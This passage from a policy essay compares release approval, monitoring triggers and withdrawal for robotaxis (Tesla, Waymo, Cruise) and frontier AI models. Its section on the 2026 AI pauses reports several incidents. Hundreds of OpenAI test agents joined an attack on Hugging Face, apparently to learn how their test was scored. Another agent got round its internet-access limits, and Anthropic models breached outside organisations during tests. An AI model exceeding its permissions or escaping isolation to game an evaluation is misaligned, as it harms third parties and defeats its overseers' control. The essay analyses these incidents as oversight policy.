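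Self-driving cars more often need a regulator's approval before release. The UN's Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer needs approval from an authority before it can sell such a car. The authority examines how the company manages safety as well as how the car performs, and can withdraw its approval later. The United States is not part of the agreement behind these approvals.

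Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, also gives the government this decision. A minister must authorise a self-driving vehicle, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government must set the safety standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". It planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

### The audit of Tesla's Cybercab

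In the United States, a carmaker can certify that its own vehicles meet the safety standards set by NHTSA, and the agency can check afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way and began carrying customers in it on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles and the data behind Tesla's certificate. The agency wanted to know how much Tesla had relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply to a car without a permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The audit does not mean that NHTSA has found Tesla broke the rules.

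A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. One concerned a standard that requires the driver to work the brakes with a foot control (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026). In others, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them might have broken the ban on disabling required safety equipment. Tesla acknowledges in its guide for emergency crews that some Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals for testing, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

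NHTSA has considerable power to get answers. Primary Ignition reports a maximum penalty of $139 million, and up to 15 years in prison for an officer who signs a false response. Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond and got one more month, until 30 October. The public has much less power to get answers, and Tesla's public filing was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Tesla kept the cars running throughout and expanded the service.

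Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, applied for an exemption from eight standards in August 2025, after NHTSA had looked into Zoox's earlier self-certification. It began commercial service under the exemption in July 2026, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit*. Exemptions of this kind cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox therefore waited about 11 months and accepted a limit on its fleet, while Tesla launched at once, at the risk that NHTSA would later find its certificate invalid.

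The disputed standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and turn signals, so whether a car meets them does not show how well its software drives. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed updating the brake standard for automated vehicles, which suggests that it does not consider a brake pedal essential in every driverless car. But until the rule changes, a company that decides for itself which standards apply is judging its own case for its car.

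### Whether the developer should decide

Developers understand their systems better than anyone else, and they can act faster. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. NHTSA needed eight weeks to get Tesla's answers about the Cybercab's controls. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a regulator that took eight weeks to examine each model would still have been examining the first when the second was ready.

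Developers have also held back releases when doing so put them at some disadvantage. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Aurora delayed its driverless trucks until it had completed its safety case.

Regulators who approve a release still rely on the developer's knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX before it carried passengers, but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency.

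The argument against letting developers decide is that the people deciding usually gain from a launch. Uber gave the job of assessing risk to the person who ran operations, and Cruise's top executives rejected a shutdown that would have hurt their business. Neither case proves that money determined the decision. Both companies were also investigated because their cars had injured or killed someone. A release that a chief executive quietly stops is unlikely to prompt a long report, so the published cases probably make developers look worse than they are. But companies are happy to publicise their own restraint, and outsiders rarely hear about an objection that an executive overruled unless an accident follows.

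It makes sense for the developer's staff to produce the evidence, because they know the system, and to have the power to stop it at once, because they can act quickly. But this doesn't justify giving the person who wants the launch sole power to refuse it. A company could let its head of safety halt a release alone but require a second signature, from someone outside the launch team, to start or resume one. Under that rule, Cruise's safety team could have taken the cars out of service on 3 October, and Vogt and West would have had to persuade someone else to return them.

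Such a rule would sometimes stop a safe service. Suspending robotaxis for a few days is reasonable to check whether the cars might drag someone, but delaying a frontier model for weeks could cost its developer a lot of money and leave defenders without a useful tool. A veto is also of little use if the chief executive can fire the head of safety for using it, so the board should control that appointment.

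## Monitoring after release and withdrawing permission

When a developer approves a release, it predicts how the system will behave in use. The prediction may be wrong, so the developer or a regulator needs a way to withdraw permission. Before the release, they should decide what to monitor, which result starts a review, who can withdraw permission, and what the developer must show to get it back.

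### Single events and rates

A single-event trigger starts a review after one event of a specified kind, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, while a rate trigger starts one when events become more frequent than expected.

Rate triggers suit events that even a safe system has occasionally. Suppose a robotaxi service expects ten minor crashes a month. If crashes are independent, chance alone will produce 15 or more in about 8 per cent of months, so a trigger set at 15 would give a false alarm about once a year. If the true rate doubled, the service would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching 15 in the first month. A trigger set at 20 would give a false alarm only about once in 24 years, but it would miss the doubling in the first month almost half the time. Because a false alarm leads only to a review, 15 is the better choice.

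The trigger also has to account for miles driven. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A trigger based on the number of crashes would have gone off just because the fleet had grown.

Serious events are too rare for this method. If a service expects one serious injury every ten months and the rate doubles, the increase could take years to detect. Investigating each injury is more informative.

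One event is also enough, even if nobody is hurt, when it reveals a fault that will probably recur. The cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so if one of them drives between traffic cones into a closed lane, others may do the same. The company should suspend at least the affected part of the service if the fault could kill someone before the review ends.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

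Waymo had already restricted its freeway driving twice in 2026 before California intervened in November. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how it identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

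Because Waymo owns its cars, it could carry out the recall by updating their software. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and slowed any car that might be in one. All the driverless cars had it by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to trips without paying customers.

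The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered the same construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and several officers had to block its path.

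Waymo restricted its operations on 6 November, but three more cars entered construction zones marked with cones on 9 November. The company added more restrictions over the next two days, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide the same day, including those in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The public did not learn of the ban until 17 November.

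Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over people directing traffic by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles. In May, one of its cars stopped for a police officer at a junction, then lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles. It drove on without a signal to proceed and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished the software update for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

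At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy for the first fault. Its interim remedy is to keep driverless cars off freeways. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that city rides continue, as does freeway testing with trained specialists at the wheel.

A federal recall would not have taken the cars off the freeways by itself. Once a company has reported a defect, US law forbids it to sell or deliver the affected vehicles until it has repaired them, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in a letter about an earlier recall. This ban has little effect on cars that a robotaxi company already owns and operates. The DMV could stop them in California because it controls Waymo's permits, but elsewhere Waymo made the decision itself.

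Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Even if that is right, an average across all its driving is little help in judging how the cars behave near road workers. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have set off a trigger based on its crash rate.

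The repeated incidents were a good reason for the DMV to act before anyone got hurt, and Waymo had already tried to fix the problem more than once. The ban may make some trips less safe, because some passengers will take longer routes on city streets or switch to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. But the DMV left the rest of the service running.

Waymo's recall over how its cars behave around school buses also raises doubt about whether its repairs work. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reported that its cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing. It had already updated the software on all the affected vehicles. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations happened after the update.

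### What the freeway gate had tested

Waymo carried employees on driverless freeway trips for well over a year before it offered them to the public in November 2025. It knew that closures could be a problem, as Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). But Waymo's published release criteria do not specify how many lane closures the cars must handle correctly, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it tested the cars on closures.

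A careful test could miss such a fault. Suppose a fleet encounters 50 closures a day and wrongly enters one in 180. It would enter about 11 in 40 days, the same number that Waymo reported between 1 October and 9 November. If the fleet's developer had tested the cars on 300 closures before launch, they would have had a 19 per cent chance of making no mistakes. That clean record would have ruled out only failure rates above one in 100, by the rule of three.

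The calculation treats every encounter as independent, but Waymo's failures came in groups. Of the 24 incidents in its two freeway recalls, 18 happened on four dates. A test should therefore count how many different closures the software can handle, since sending ten cars through the same closure adds little more evidence than sending one.

When failures come in groups, the company also has a chance to limit the damage by acting after the first one. If Waymo had closed the stretch of Route 101 to its fleet as soon as the first car entered the construction zone on 5 November, it might have kept the other two out, unless they arrived at almost the same time.

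The closures also differed. The cars in Phoenix missed signs on ramps, and those in the Bay Area drove between cones. In the autumn, patrol or construction vehicles marked some of the closed lanes. Software that handled the spring closures correctly could still have failed on ones that looked different. Waymo may have tested many other kinds of closure before it returned to freeways in the summer, but it evidently didn't test enough of them.

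To get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV has not announced a date or a required number of successful tests. It could use the earlier failure rate of 11 incidents in 40 days, or one every 3.6 days, as a guide. If the same number of cars returned to the same freeways, 11 days without an incident would suggest, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 109 days without an incident, or longer if failures still came in groups.

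Waymo can't collect that evidence from driverless cars in California while the ban lasts. It will have to combine simulation and staged closures with drives in which a specialist can take over, and the DMV will have to judge when the results are good enough.

### Cruise's crash and its disclosure

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits after a single crash and never resumed its driverless service. On 2 October 2023, one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her. She survived with serious injuries.

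Cruise's staff relied on a video to tell regulators about the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the first meeting, but the DMV said it had seen only the first part of the crash. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars.

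The crash alone explains Cruise's recall and would probably have justified a suspension, because another car could have made the same mistake. But Cruise developed a software fix within weeks. If the crash had been the only problem, the company could have applied to return after showing that the fix worked. Waymo kept running its service after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, although two federal agencies opened investigations. The comparison is imperfect because Cruise's car made a separate and very dangerous mistake after the first impact.

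The penalties were mainly for how Cruise disclosed the crash. The company agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case over a false report. It also dismissed nine executives after reviewing its response to the crash.

These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. The loss of trust probably did more damage. A regulator relies on the developer's own data to decide whether a repair works, so a company that has given a misleading account of one crash will find it harder to convince officials of anything else.

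General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. By then Cruise had resumed testing with safety drivers in a few cities. The crash and the disclosure contributed to the closure by keeping the driverless service off the road for more than a year, but General Motors might have given up such an expensive business anyway.

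### The AI companies' pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026 after their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The most serious known case was the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR, which investigated it, found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

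The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A trigger can't work if the developer doesn't know that the event has happened.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's cyber abilities | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the largest planned run | Customers' use of released models, and Astra work that met stricter rules | New security requirements in place | Met for the largest run, which went ahead on 28 August |
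| OpenAI, September | An agent got round limits on its internet access during training | The affected run, then other training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's confidence that it had additional safeguards | Unclear |
| Anthropic, summer | Breaches of outside organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Releases of new Claude models | No clear public condition | Unclear for the external evaluations |

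OpenAI's August condition was fairly specific. The company had to put new requirements in place before the largest run, but outsiders could not check whether they were adequate. On 20 September, about three weeks after the run went ahead, another agent got past OpenAI's restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then announced a pause covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

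The Associated Press instead linked that pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI acted within days if the September event prompted the pause, but took much longer if the summer incidents did.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it gave no test result that would justify that confidence. The company announced new safety requirements in November, which may mean that it considered the condition met, but adopting requirements does not show that they work. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in a separate decision that did not depend on when training resumed.

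Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest breach happened in April, at least three months earlier. On 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training. Nine days later, it disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic had good reason to stop the evaluations, because the test setup had allowed the models to reach real targets. But a long halt would leave the company knowing less about its models' abilities. It therefore needed to repair the test environments and show that they were isolated before using them again with a highly capable model.

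One confirmed break-in was a good enough reason for both companies to pause. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and those copies may share the same fault, so waiting for the rate of attacks to rise would put more outsiders at risk. A trigger based on rate is better for frequent, minor events, such as an agent asking for access it doesn't need.

### Reporting, recall and withdrawal

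Companies that run self-driving cars must report crashes to NHTSA, usually within five days if they are serious. This rule does not cover a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything. NHTSA can learn of such an incident through a recall, because a manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. But the company has some control over when it makes that determination. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the June recall three weeks after the May incidents.

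AI developers have newer reporting duties. Those that follow the EU's code of practice have up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's definition of such an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent's break-in to a company's systems might not clearly qualify.

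These deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents. Victims should therefore also be able to report incidents, and regulators should be able to ask several developers to check their records.

| | Robotaxi fleet | Model on the developer's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can monitor | Each car's driving and location | Use of its service, subject to privacy limits | Very little use on other people's computers |
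| How it can repair a fault | Update or ground the whole fleet | Change the model or block certain uses | Publish a new version and hope that users switch |
| How far it can withdraw the system | Completely, if it owns the cars | Almost completely, unless someone has stolen the weights | It can stop distribution but can't recall copies |

A robotaxi company can also withdraw part of its service, as Waymo did with freeways. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can turn off access to tools or block requests about a dangerous subject. These restrictions cause less disruption than a full shutdown, but they work only if they cover the fault. For example, Waymo's narrower limits of 6 November failed within three days.

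Once a developer has published a model's weights, people who have downloaded them can share copies and train the model further to remove its refusals, even if a regulator orders websites to take the weights down. The developer therefore has to rely more on checks before release, because monitoring and recall are less effective afterward. If later tests reveal a dangerous ability, the developer can warn people and help defenders prepare, but it can't undo the release.

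A developer can reduce this risk by first offering the model only through its own servers for several months, watching for misuse while it can still cut off access. Finding no misuse in that period would not show that publishing the weights was safe, because users of the hosted version could not alter the model or remove its safeguards. Before publishing the weights, the developer would also have to test versions of the model modified to remove its refusals.
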